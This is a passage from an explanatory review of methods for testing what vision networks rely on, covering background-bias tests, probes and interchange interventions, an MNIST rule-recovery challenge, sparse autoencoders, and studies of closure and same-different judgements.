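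*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt et al., 2022) used the same kind of images to test two more elaborate explanations. One presented concepts that an algorithm had found in the network, and the other showed counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to change the network's answer. The study compared both with a baseline that used only the network's outputs. People had trouble interpreting the concepts and could not identify the relevant properties. The counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the baseline.

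This study did not test heat maps, so it can't show that they fail on Two4Two. It does suggest that the difficulty is not confined to heat maps, because even a counterfactual, which can show a change of colour as well as its location, did not give people a clear advantage over looking at examples and outputs.

### Searching for bias in the background

If a heat map may miss an unknown cue, a researcher can instead remove the object and see whether the rest of the image still predicts the label. Erukude (2024), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, a thesis released more widely in 2025, tried this on six datasets. One test used only a 20 × 20 pixel square from the top-left corner, which usually contained no part of the object. Another divided the image into tiles and shuffled them, with tiles as small as one pixel. Erukude trained a new VGG-16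 network on each version:

| Dataset | Whole image | Corner only | Single pixels shuffled | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 ImageNet classes) | 59% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| Natural Images | 85% | 27.6% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
| CT scans of lungs | 70% | 44% | 38% | 25% |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 100% | 27.8% | 20% | 5% |
| Yale Faces | 70% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 6.7% |
| Caltech 20 | 36.6% | 12.7% | 11.6% | 5% |

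The corner predicted the label better than chance in every dataset. COIL-20 had the largest gain relative to chance, which fits how it was made, with a single camera photographing every object in a controlled setting. Small differences in light or camera temperature between sessions could leave traces in the background. In photographs from the web, a corner may contain useful context, such as sky behind an airplane. Erukude recognises that the corner test can't distinguish such context from accidental traces of how the picture was taken.

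Erukude also treats success on shuffled pixels as a sign of bias, but it could come from the size and brightness of the objects. Shuffling changes where the pixels are but not how many there are of each colour, so a large pale object on a black background still leaves more pale pixels than a small one. These differences could explain the 20% on COIL-20 without any contribution from the background.

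Erukude applied several transforms to separate context from accidental background noise. The most promising was the wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine detail while preserving information about position. With one type of wavelet, accuracy on whole images fell from 59% to 50% for Imagenette and from 85% to 73% for Natural Images. It stayed at 100% for COIL-20 and rose from 70% to 80% for Yale Faces. Erukude concludes that the transform brings out hidden signals in datasets made under controlled conditions.

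The evidence for this is weak. Accuracy on the COIL-20 corners rose from 27.8% to 31.4%, but that is only 5 more correct answers among 140 test images. Accuracy on the Yale Faces corners fell slightly. Accuracy on the CT corners rose more, from 44% to 56%, but dropped to 33% when Erukude smoothed the images before the transform. The lower scores on natural photographs could also mean that the transform made the objects harder to recognise.

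Like the scores of the networks trained on shape, texture or colour alone, these scores measure how well a cue predicts the label, not whether a network trained on whole images uses it. A researcher could test that by replacing the corner of each test image with the corner of an image from another class and checking whether the original network then predicts that other class.

### What heat maps can establish

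The results support a limited use of heat maps. Heat maps can show which of two separate objects determines a label and confirm that a network responds to a visible mark the researcher already suspects. They have also drawn attention to problems in real data. Erukude describes an analysis of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Class activation maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, sometimes over text. A researcher who saw this could cover the text and check whether the diagnosis changed.

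Researchers disagree about how far tests with artificial cues apply to such cases. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on the Two4Two dataset would probably do badly on natural images with overlapping features, because the dataset contains the same difficulty in a simpler form. *AttributionLab* (2023) defends fully synthetic tests as a controlled way to examine a method before using it elsewhere, but concedes that the settings may look primitive compared with real datasets and networks.

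Tests with planted cues are more convincing when the cue has a natural counterpart. A planted hospital tag closely resembles the metal token that networks have used to detect pneumonia. A blurred background resembles natural cues that affect much of an image without standing out. Adebayo and colleagues cite one such cue, the type of scanner, which a network for detecting hip fractures relied on. The tests are less convincing when the cue is a single pixel, which is smaller than most natural cues, or when the network is trained on random labels and has no useful object to learn about. Failures in these tests show that a heat map method can mislead, but not how often it will mislead on ordinary photographs. Success on a large, isolated tag is also weak evidence that a method will find subtler cues.

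Heat maps are still common evidence for whether a network relies on shape or texture. *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a network trained on bird photographs that places penguins near auks and albatrosses, although penguins have unusually dense, scale-like feathers. The researchers argue from this that the network represents body plan more than texture, and they cite Grad-CAM maps that cover the entire bird as further support. But feathers cover the entire bird too, so a network that classified by plumage could produce the same maps. Changing the plumage in the photographs while keeping the outline fixed would test the claim more directly.

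## Recovering features from a network's internal activations

A network's activations can sometimes separate features that share the same pixels, such as a bird's plumage and its body plan, because different combinations of units may represent them. Researchers use probes to find what information the activations contain and interventions to test which of that information affects the network's output.

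### Reading a feature, then changing it

To train a probe, a researcher starts with images in which the feature is known and varies independently of other features. The researcher runs them through the network, records the activations a at one layer, and uses some of the images to fit a simple classifier such as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the feature is present. Fitting adjusts only w and b, and the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on the remaining images and compares the result with guessing and with a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

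In the drawn-head example, a probe could read the hair colour even when the final layer gave it no weight. Hair can also be decodable but unused because its effects cancel out. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units. The outline signal o is +1 for a round head and −1 for a long one, and the hair signal h is +1 for dark hair and −1 for light hair. The network computes

a₁ = o + h

a₂ = o − h

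score = a₁ + a₂ = 2o

and answers A if the score is positive. The difference a₁ − a₂ equals 2h, so a probe can read the hair colour perfectly. Both units carry the hair signal and both affect the score, but the hair cancels out when the network adds them.

An interchange intervention tests this by transferring one feature from a source image to a base image inside the network. In this example, the base is a round head with dark hair and has activations (2, 0), and the source is a long head with light hair and has activations (−2, 0). To transfer the hair, the researcher keeps the base's sum of 2 and replaces its difference of 2 with the source's −2. This gives (0, 2), the activations of a round head with light hair. The score is still 2, so hair has no effect. To transfer the outline, the researcher keeps the base's difference and replaces its sum with the source's −2, which gives (0, −2).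 The score drops to −2 and the answer changes to B.

Ablation, a cruder intervention that switches off whole units, would mislead the researcher here. Setting the first unit to zero changes the score to o − h, which depends on hair as much as on outline, even though the intact network ignores hair.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of evidence. They count a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Decoding alone can fail, and their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. A system can therefore use information that no simple probe could read.

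### A rule hidden in a digit classifier

Researchers who study how networks work internally usually choose the network and the task themselves, and may choose ones that suit their methods. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a contest that Stephen Casper set in February 2023 to avoid this. He made up a rule that divided the MNIST digits into two classes of about equal size, trained a small convolutional network on 50,000 digits with those labels, and published the network without the rule. Entrants had to recover the rule and explain how the network applied it.

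The network labelled 95.58% of the test digits correctly. Casper revealed that one sentence could describe the rule and gave a picture of a handwritten 1 as a hint.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the solution by working backwards from the output. The network computes one score for each class from the 200 units in its last hidden layer. Only the difference between the scores affects the answer, so they subtracted one class's weights from the other's to see how each unit influenced the answer.

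They then reduced the 200 activations to principal components. The first two captured roughly 90% of the variance, and a plot of one against the other formed a V. Class 0 digits lay near the corner and class 1 digits along the two arms, which suggested that class 1 contained two different kinds of image.

To learn what the arms represented, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn generated, for each unit, an input picture that would activate it strongly. Two types of picture stood out, a 1 and the negative of a 1. The units that responded to a 1 were active along one arm, and those that responded to its negative were active along the other. The hint picture lay further out on the first arm than any other digit. The most extreme digit on the second arm was a 0, which did not help explain the arm, but the negative of the hint matched the arm's direction.

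The label therefore seemed to depend on how closely a digit resembled the hint. After some trial and error, they settled on the measure

S = Σ x (c − ½)

where x is a pixel of the digit, from 0 to 255, and c is the same pixel of the hint, from 0 to 1. Their rule assigns a digit to class 0 if S is between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 otherwise.

Casper's rule used a different formula, the L1 distance

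D = Σ |x − c|

with both pictures on the same scale. Digits at a small or large distance from the hint belonged to class 1, and those at a medium distance to class 0. A little algebra shows that the two rules are nearly the same. With both pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, |x − c| = x + c − 2xc whenever at least one of them is pure black or pure white. Summing over the picture gives D = Σc − 2S. Since Σc is the same for every digit, a middle band of S is also a middle band of D. The rules can differ only through pixels that are grey in both pictures, which occur mainly at the edges of strokes.

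Apart from a constant, the distance is the amount of white in the digit that falls outside the hint's stroke minus the amount that falls on it. On this scale, the recovered thresholds put a digit in class 0 if the difference is between about 61 and 136 white pixels.

### Testing the explanation

According to Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 48 units in the last hidden layer detect the hint, 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing. The units in both detecting groups raise the score for class 1, and the network defaults to class 0 when neither group responds.

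They first tested this by setting the detectors to zero. But the units that detect the negative have a resting value below zero, so this activated them slightly, and the network classified almost every digit as class 1. They therefore replaced each activation with the lowest value it took on any digit.

On digits closer to the negative, switching off the negative detectors reduced agreement with the network's original labels to about 50%, while switching off the hint detectors made almost no difference. On digits closer to the hint, the effects were reversed. The network probably fell back to class 0 for every digit rather than guessing. About half the digits were already in class 0, so they would keep their label.

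The most demanding test was causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct. Units that supposedly do nothing received their activations from a random digit. Detectors that should have been inactive received theirs from another digit that should also leave them inactive, and detectors that should have been active received theirs from a digit with a similar value of S. With all these replacements made at once, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same, as long as the values of S differed by no more than 1%.

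This is close to the best result one could expect, because the recovered rule agreed with the network on only 96.2% of digits. The two researchers think the network's errors plausibly explain the remaining 3.8%, since the network departs from Casper's rule on about 4.4% of test digits. The similar percentages support this explanation but don't show that both sets of disagreements involve the same digits. Comparing the recovered rule directly with Casper's labels would show whether the explanation is right.

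Their tests cover only the last hidden layer. They show that this layer contains two groups of detectors and that the network's answer depends on them, but they do not show how the earlier convolutional layers measure the resemblance.

The rule was recoverable partly because it depends on a single quantity, the network had learned a close approximation to it, and the label accounted for most of the variation in one layer. Casper's hint also helped. He regrets giving it because it allowed one person to find the rule by trying out inputs, without studying the network's internals, but he is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

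Casper's other challenge lacked some of these advantages. He trained a small transformer to classify pairs of whole numbers by a rule with several interacting conditions. The transformer reached 97.27% accuracy, slightly more than the digit classifier. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it worked but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from it, because it seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby examples. A network can therefore match a rule's labels on nearly every input without implementing anything like the rule's steps.

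In a later contest, described in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants recovered hidden features from a larger network. The organisers had trained an ImageNet network to associate each of four secret triggers, all natural features, with a chosen class. Of the five successful entries, two found all four triggers, two found three and one found one. Entrants knew which class each trigger produced, so their search was narrower than that of a researcher who doesn't know whether a network has a hidden cue.

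### Features that take up little of the variance

Principal components revealed the rule in the digit classifier because the label dominated the activations. But Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that a network can compute a feature perfectly even when that feature accounts for very little of the variance in the activations (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024).

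A fully connected network learned to answer two questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether a particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network answered both perfectly on new lists, computing each answer from a weighted sum of the activations in the same last hidden layer.

To measure how much of that layer each feature took up, the researchers reversed the direction of a probe and predicted the activations from the feature. If aᵢ is the list of activations for input i, measured from their averages, and fᵢ is the value of the feature, the share of variance explained is

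R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − W fᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖²

where W holds the best-fitting weights. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

An invented layer with similar proportions shows what an analyst could miss. Let the easy feature e and the hard feature h each be +1 or −1. The layer has five independent directions:

| Direction | Activation | Variance | Share of total |
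|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √10 · e | 10 | 50% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Variation unrelated to either feature | 3 each | 15% each |
| 5 | h | 1 | 5% |

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so the hard feature, h, comes last. A plot of the first two components would show two clear clusters, one for each value of e, but would not show h. Even the first four components, which account for 95% of the variance, would leave h out. A probe would still decode h perfectly, because the fifth direction encodes it.

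Representational similarity analysis has the same weakness. The squared distance between two inputs increases by 40 if e differs and by 4 if h differs. If the unrelated variation is normally distributed, the distances correlate at 0.80 with a table marking which pairs of inputs differ in e, but at 0.08 with the equivalent table for h.

Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Suppose a second network computes only e and a third computes only h. In each, the feature has a variance of 10, and unrelated variation specific to that network has a variance of 9. The first network's distances would correlate at 0.65 with the second's and 0.06 with the third's, although the first network computes both features equally well.

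Lampinen and colleagues found these effects in their trained networks. When they kept only the first two principal components, the network's accuracy was perfect on the easy question but at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. Networks that computed two hard features could be less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

The researchers also checked that the small hard signal affected the answer. For each feature, they subtracted the predicted activations without the feature from those with it, then shifted the network's activations by positive or negative multiples of this difference. They could reverse the answer to either question on every input, and the other answer stayed the same unless the shift along the hard direction was extremely large. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller shift than reversing the easy one. In the invented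 layer, reversing h takes a shift of 2 and reversing e takes a shift of 6.3. A feature's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to its importance for the output.

### Why the shares differ

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Networks normally learn the easy feature first, and training a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one narrowed the gap. Frequency has a similar effect. A feature present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, even though the network computed both perfectly.

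A network can also represent a hard feature in several ways. To decide whether exactly one of two entries is 1, it can compute "at least one" and "both", or it can compute "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These intermediate steps produce different activations, and a regression on the final answer captures only part of them. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance from every pattern of the relevant entries and trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

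In image networks, the feature that explained the most variance depended on the architecture. The researchers trained networks to name the colour, texture and shape of an object, with a separate output for each. At the final pooling layer, colour explained the most variance in convolutional networks without shortcut connections, while shape explained the most in ResNets, even though both types of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When the images contained three objects and the networks gave binary answers, some about a single object and others about whether two objects matched, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both types of network.

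These reversals make the bias difficult to correct for in a network whose features are unknown. They also affect how to interpret similarity scores like those from the face-identification network, since a low score for a property may mean only that other properties account for more of the variance in that layer. A probe is less vulnerable to this problem, but a researcher has to suspect a feature before probing for it.

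The bias can also influence what a later classifier learns. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a trained network's activations, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both predicted the label strongly, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. This could matter for experiments that retrain only the last layer, as Tio did with face shapes, because the new layer may rely more on whichever cue the earlier training made prominent.

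### Swapping colour, shape and background

An interchange intervention was easy in the invented two-unit layer because the directions for hair and outline were known, but in a real network the researcher has to find them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find directions along which swaps have the predicted effect on the output. Its measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that have this effect.

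Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, used the method on vision transformers. Each image contained two objects, drawn from 16 shapes and 16 colours, and the network had to classify whether the objects matched in both shape and colour. A transformer pretrained with CLIP scored at least 97% on new images.

Suppose the two objects have the same shape but different colours, so the correct answer is "different". If the researchers have found the direction for colour, they can replace one object's colour signal with one from another image so that the colours match. The network should then answer "same". Lepori and colleagues found separate sets of directions for colour and shape in the early layers, and could change one property without disturbing the other.

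They also inserted colour and shape signals that came from no real image. Sums of real signals worked well in early layers, and interpolations between real signals worked to some extent, but random signals did not work. The comparison therefore extends to some unfamiliar values but not to arbitrary ones, and an intervention may fail simply because the inserted activations are too unlike any the network normally produces.

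The method searches for directions that change the network's answer as predicted. Lepori and colleagues note that critics consider it too flexible when misused, since it may find directions that don't reflect how the network normally works. Testing the directions on new pairs of images guards against overfitting but can't fully answer this objection.

The image design also helped because each object lay within either one patch or exactly four patches of the transformer's input, so the researchers knew which activations belonged to it. In a convolutional network, by contrast, a late unit's receptive field can cover both objects and the background.

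A student report from Stanford, Bunnapradist's *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, tried the method on ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The network learned to distinguish three classes of image, each with its own pair of shapes and its own background colour. Each shape had the same colour in every image, so shape, shape colour and background all predicted the label. The network classified every test image correctly. Interchange intervention accuracy was 95% for background colour, 76% for shape colour and 68% for shape.

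Bunnapradist concludes that the network depended most on the background. The difference between the figures for shape and shape colour is too small to interpret, because each figure comes from 60 pairs and has a sampling error of roughly 11 or 12 percentage points. Bunnapradist also appears to have fitted and scored the directions on the same pairs, which would inflate the figures.

The result for the background is more plausible, partly because the background covered most of each picture and was highly available. But in each pair, the source image was a copy of the base with one feature changed, so a conflict test on the changed pictures would show which feature the network followed, without any search for directions. An interchange intervention is more informative than a conflict test when the researcher wants to know where the network represents the feature, or whether that feature can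 change separately from others.

### Sparse autoencoders and known features

Probes and alignment searches both start from a feature the researcher has named. A sparse autoencoder is a method for proposing features without such a list. It converts a network's activations x into a longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then reconstructs the activations from them:

z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b))

x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

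Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while only a few latents are active for each image. The function σ sets the others to zero. Researchers hope that each latent will then correspond to one recognisable feature, such as stripes.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Three types explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test, so it was possible to find them.

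Another risk, identified by Lampinen and colleagues, is that an autoencoder trained to minimise reconstruction error may neglect a hard feature with a small share of the variance, because capturing high-variance features reduces the error most. In the invented layer, an autoencoder could omit h and still reconstruct 95% of the variance.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the outputs of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. They then looked for latents that matched attributes people had labelled in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They scored each match by F₁ = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. If a latent is active for 100 birds, including 60 of the 80 with striped bellies, P is 0.6, R is 0.75 and F₁ is 0.67. Because an autoencoder may split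 one attribute between several latents, they also matched attributes to groups of up to three latents, which gave better scores.

A latent could match "striped belly" by responding to something else that striped birds have in common. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute but kept the bird's pose and the background the same. They checked the edits automatically and manually, and discarded those that failed. Their score is the rise in activity of the latents matched to the new attribute plus the fall in activity of those matched to the old one. For example, the edits might replace solid bellies with striped ones. If the share of pictures in which the "striped" latents are active rises from 20% to 60%, and the share for the "solid" latents falls from 70% to 40%, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

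The score was near zero for untrained autoencoders and clearly higher for trained ones. Some existing measures failed this basic check, and one scored the untrained autoencoder higher than the trained ones.

The two tests could also give conflicting results. With TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with labelled attributes improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, but the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. Many latents in the larger autoencoders therefore probably matched an attribute because they responded to properties that occur with it.

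All the autoencoders matched the bird attributes much less well than probes trained directly on CLIP's representations. The representations contained the information, but the autoencoders had not isolated it in individual latents or small groups of latents. Failing to find a latent for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks that feature.

Klotz and colleagues describe the response to edited pictures as causal alignment, but they intervene on the image. This shows that changing the bird's belly changes the latents, but it doesn't show that the latents affect any answer. They suggest testing this in future work by changing the matched latents and checking whether a classifier's predictions change accordingly.

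## Closed outlines and same-different judgements

An outline is closed if a pen can trace it back to the starting point without crossing a gap. Closure is a global property, meaning that it depends on the whole figure. A short stretch of the line cannot show that the outline is closed, because there may be a gap elsewhere. Whether two figures have the same shape also depends on more than one part of the picture. A network that labels such pictures correctly may not represent the global property, because a local cue may predict the same label in a particular set of pictures.

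### Telling closed outlines from open ones

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) tested this with line drawings 256 pixels wide on a grey background. Each drawing had a main outline of three to nine straight segments that was either closed or had a gap of 20 to 50 pixels. Between 10 and 25 distracting lines, called flankers, surrounded the outline. Each flanker had one or two segments, 32 to 64 pixels long. The drawings came in pairs that had the same flankers and differed only in the main outline.

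Because the number of flankers varies, a network can't solve the task just by counting line ends. A gap adds two line ends, the same number as an extra flanker. If the picture's border cuts off no flankers, a network that only counted line ends would score at most about 53%.

Funke and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 14,000 drawings. It classified 99.95% of new drawings correctly. Nineteen people scored 88.39% on a different version of the task, in which they saw two drawings for a tenth of a second each and chose the one with the closed outline. The difference in method makes the two scores hard to compare.

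The researchers then tested the network on 15 altered sets of drawings without further training:

| Accuracy | Changes to the drawings |
|---|---|
| Stayed high | No flankers; flankers with one long and one short segment; extra curved flankers; a dashed closed flanker; more segments in the main outline; curved outlines up to 100 pixels across |
| Fell | Curved outlines 150 pixels across; lines without the usual grey pixels at their edges |
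| Near chance | Three changes of line width; two changes of line colour; dashed curved outlines |

People did not have this trouble with colour, scoring 90.52% when the lines were white. Funke and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned the concept of closedness, but they warned that a system can fail a test despite having the underlying ability.

If a network's early filters detected only thin black lines, it would fail on white lines even if its later layers could correctly work out whether detected lines close up. The researchers chose the best decision threshold for each test set, so a simple shift in the network's scores can't explain the failures. To find out whether the early or later layers are responsible, a researcher could retrain only the early layers on an unrelated task with white lines, then test the unchanged later layers on closure.

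Some of the successes are also weak evidence. Without flankers, any line end means the outline is open, so a network could classify these drawings by detecting a single line end.

### What small patches are enough for

Funke and colleagues tested whether the task needed global information by training BagNet-33, whose receptive fields are only 33 pixels wide. The network adds up the evidence from separate patches and cannot follow a line from one patch to the next. Its accuracy was still close to 90%.

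A BagNet's score comes directly from its patches, so the researchers could see how much each patch contributed. The strongest evidence for an open outline was often a line end on a short segment. All the flankers had long segments, while the main outline could have short ones, so a short segment with a free end usually belonged to an open main outline. This local cue remained even though the researchers had matched the two classes carefully.

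ResNet-50 did not depend heavily on BagNet's cue. When the flankers had one long and one short segment, they also produced free ends on short segments, and BagNet failed while ResNet-50 still did well. ResNet-50 may have traced the outline, or it may have used another feature that is too large for a 33-pixel patch but smaller than the whole figure, such as two line ends facing each other across a gap.

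If BagNet had scored 50%, the evidence that ResNet-50 uses global processing would have been stronger, although a 60-pixel cue could still have explained ResNet-50's success.

### Five checks for comparisons with people

Funke and colleagues draw five recommendations from this and two other case studies:

- **Isolate the property being studied.** People and networks differ in many ways at once, so a difference in performance rarely has one obvious cause.
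- **Align the experimental conditions.** Exposure time, instructions and previous experience can all affect the result.
- **Separate necessary from sufficient mechanisms.** A mechanism that solves a task may not be the only one that can.
- **Test how far a mechanism generalises.** It may matter for one set of images and not for another.
- **Resist human bias.** People tend to assume that a system solves a task the way they would.

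Their example for the second check is about how small a piece of a photograph can be before recognition fails. Ullman and colleagues had earlier cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The last small change reduced people's accuracy by 0.71 on average, but that of computer vision systems by only 0.14. The researchers inferred that people used features the systems lacked.

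However, the crops were the ones at which people began to fail. When Funke and colleagues instead searched for the crops at which BagNet-33 began to fail, its probability for the correct class fell by 0.99 on average. BagNet-33 therefore also changes abruptly from success to failure, but on different crops than people do. The size of its drop is less meaningful, because networks of this kind tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

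### Same or different: the first failures

In a same-different task, a network decides whether two objects in a picture match. Two blue triangles count as "same", and so do two red circles. Matthew Ricci, quoted in Quanta Magazine, describes this as about the simplest question that does not concern the image's features. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains that ordinary classification can rely on the features themselves, while this task requires describing each object and comparing the two.

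*Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) tested convolutional networks on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems with simple closed curves. In problem 1, the "same" pictures contain two identical curves in different places. Other problems concern spatial relations, such as whether one curve is inside another. The researchers trained nine networks, with two to six convolutional layers, on a million pictures for each problem. The networks did worse on the same-different problems than on the spatial ones, and on some they scored barely above chance.

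The problems also differed in the number and size of the curves, which could have explained the gap. The researchers therefore made a second set that used the same pictures for both tasks. Each picture contained small square patterns of black and white pixels. One task was to say whether any two patterns matched, and the other was to say whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other.

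Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, ran training ten times at each setting, with 20 million pictures per run. The network learned the spatial task quickly every time. On the same-different task it often failed to learn at all, and over half the runs stayed at chance when the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide. Making the patterns larger did not hurt performance, although the number of possible patterns rises from 512 at 3 × 3 pixels to about 560 trillion at 7 × 7.

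The researchers suggest that the network learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the picture from another. A small example shows why these would depend on position. Let a pattern be a row of three pixels, each 1 or −1, on a background of 0. The template multiplies the pixels in one window by 1, 2 and 4 and adds them up, then subtracts the same sum for a second window:

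| Second window contains | First sum | Second sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern (1, −1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A different pattern (1, 1, −1) | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| The same pattern, one pixel too far right (0, 1, −1) | 3 | −2 | 5 |

A difference of 0 means "same", and the template also works for new patterns. But it gives the wrong answer if the second pattern is one pixel out of place, so the network needs another template for every relative position. Two 4 × 4 patterns have about 1,400 relative positions in a 30 × 30 pixel picture and about 62,000 in a 180 × 180 pixel one. This fits the finding that the task got harder with larger pictures but not with larger patterns.

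Ricci and colleagues call the networks' method rote memorisation of arrangements. This differs from memorising pictures, because the researchers generated new pictures throughout training. They inferred that the networks had learned templates by looking at which settings were difficult, without examining the filters. A more direct test would leave some relative positions out of training. A network that had learned a separate template for each relative position should fail on those left out.

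In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre also gave a network each object in a separate channel, and the task became easy. This suggests that the hard part was separating the objects before comparing them. The researchers concluded that abstract visual reasoning probably needs feedback mechanisms such as attention and working memory, which ordinary convolutional networks lack.

### A deeper network succeeds

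Funke and colleagues tested ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on the original 23 problems. With 28,000 training pictures per problem, far fewer than the million used before, it scored above 90% on all of them. This overturned the broad claim that networks without feedback cannot learn same-different tasks. It also weakened the argument that people's success shows that feedback is needed, because the earlier experiments had compared people with lifelong visual experience to small networks trained from scratch.

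The claim that same-different tasks are harder for networks to learn still held. Accuracy fell more on the same-different problems than on the spatial ones with only 1,000 training pictures, and also when ResNet-50 started from random weights.

*A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* attributes the change to depth, citing later studies in which ResNets scored above 99% on problem 1 while AlexNet stayed at chance. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, because a ResNet-50 trained from random weights on 6,400 pictures of similar curves did no better than chance in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023). Pretraining or more training pictures also seem to be needed.

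### New kinds of picture

The successful networks were tested on new curves, but the same program had drawn both the training and test curves. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) argued that a network that had learned an abstract concept of sameness should also recognise sameness in other kinds of images. They trained networks on problem 1 and tested them on nine new sets of images.

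They measured each network's performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random "same" picture higher for "same" than a random "different" one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't drop when a network's scores are all too low but still in the right order.

The researchers compared ResNet-50 with a relation network, which examines every pair of positions in the final feature maps and was designed for reasoning about relations. Both scored above 0.9 on new pictures from problem 1. On the other sets, their scores fell in these ranges:

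| New pictures | ResNet-50 | Relation network |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open figures | 0.8 or above | 0.8 or above |
| Wider lines; a figure beside a scrambled copy | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or above |
| Filled figures | 0.7 or below | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Random line colours, bent lines, arrows | 0.7 or below | 0.7 or below |

ResNets with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern. The networks did best on the pictures most like their training pictures, so their success on problem 1 did not show that they had learned an abstract relation.

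Puebla and Bowers then trained the networks on nine of the ten sets at a time and tested them on the one left out. Performance improved, and the relation network reached at least 0.8 on every set except the bent lines and arrows. All the networks still did poorly on the bent lines and scored near 0.7 on the arrows. Puebla and Bowers concluded that same-different relations are beyond current convolutional networks.

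The two hardest sets, the bent lines and the arrows, may test whether a network registers how an object's parts fit together, though. Two different curves in problem 1 usually differ in many places, whereas the "different" objects in these sets have nearly the same parts, joined on opposite sides or pointing the opposite way. A network that compared only the parts would call them the same. It would have learned to compare objects, but from too crude a description of each. A test in which the lines differed in their parts could distinguish this from a failure to compare objects at all.

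### Which training generalises

Tartaglini and colleagues tried several kinds of pretraining and four kinds of object: closed squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. They trained each network on pairs of one kind and tested it on new pairs of all four. The best results came from networks pretrained with CLIP. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, then that of a vision transformer, in per cent:

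| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Textured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 97.7 / 99.6 | 82.9 / 97.7 | 86.9 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 96.7 |
| Characters | 82.1 / 55.3 | 97.4 / 99.4 | 92.8 / 99.6 | 91.8 / 91.2 |
| Textured shapes | 56.0 / 50.0 | 78.1 / 55.4 | 98.1 / 100 | 96.1 / 100 |
| Photographs | 50.1 / 50.0 | 59.3 / 68.0 | 93.4 / 99.8 | 97.3 / 100 |

After training on handwritten characters, ResNet-50 scored between 82% and 93% on the other three kinds of object. This is evidence that convolutional networks can apply the same-different relation to pictures unlike those in training. The transformer trained on squiggles did best overall, but ResNet-50 generalised better on average than the transformer when both were trained on characters or on textured shapes. The choice of training pictures therefore mattered at least as much as the architecture.

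The figures are medians of five runs. Two of the five runs for ResNet-50 trained on characters generalised much less well than the others, as did one of the five for the transformer trained on squiggles, so a single run could have supported either side of the dispute.

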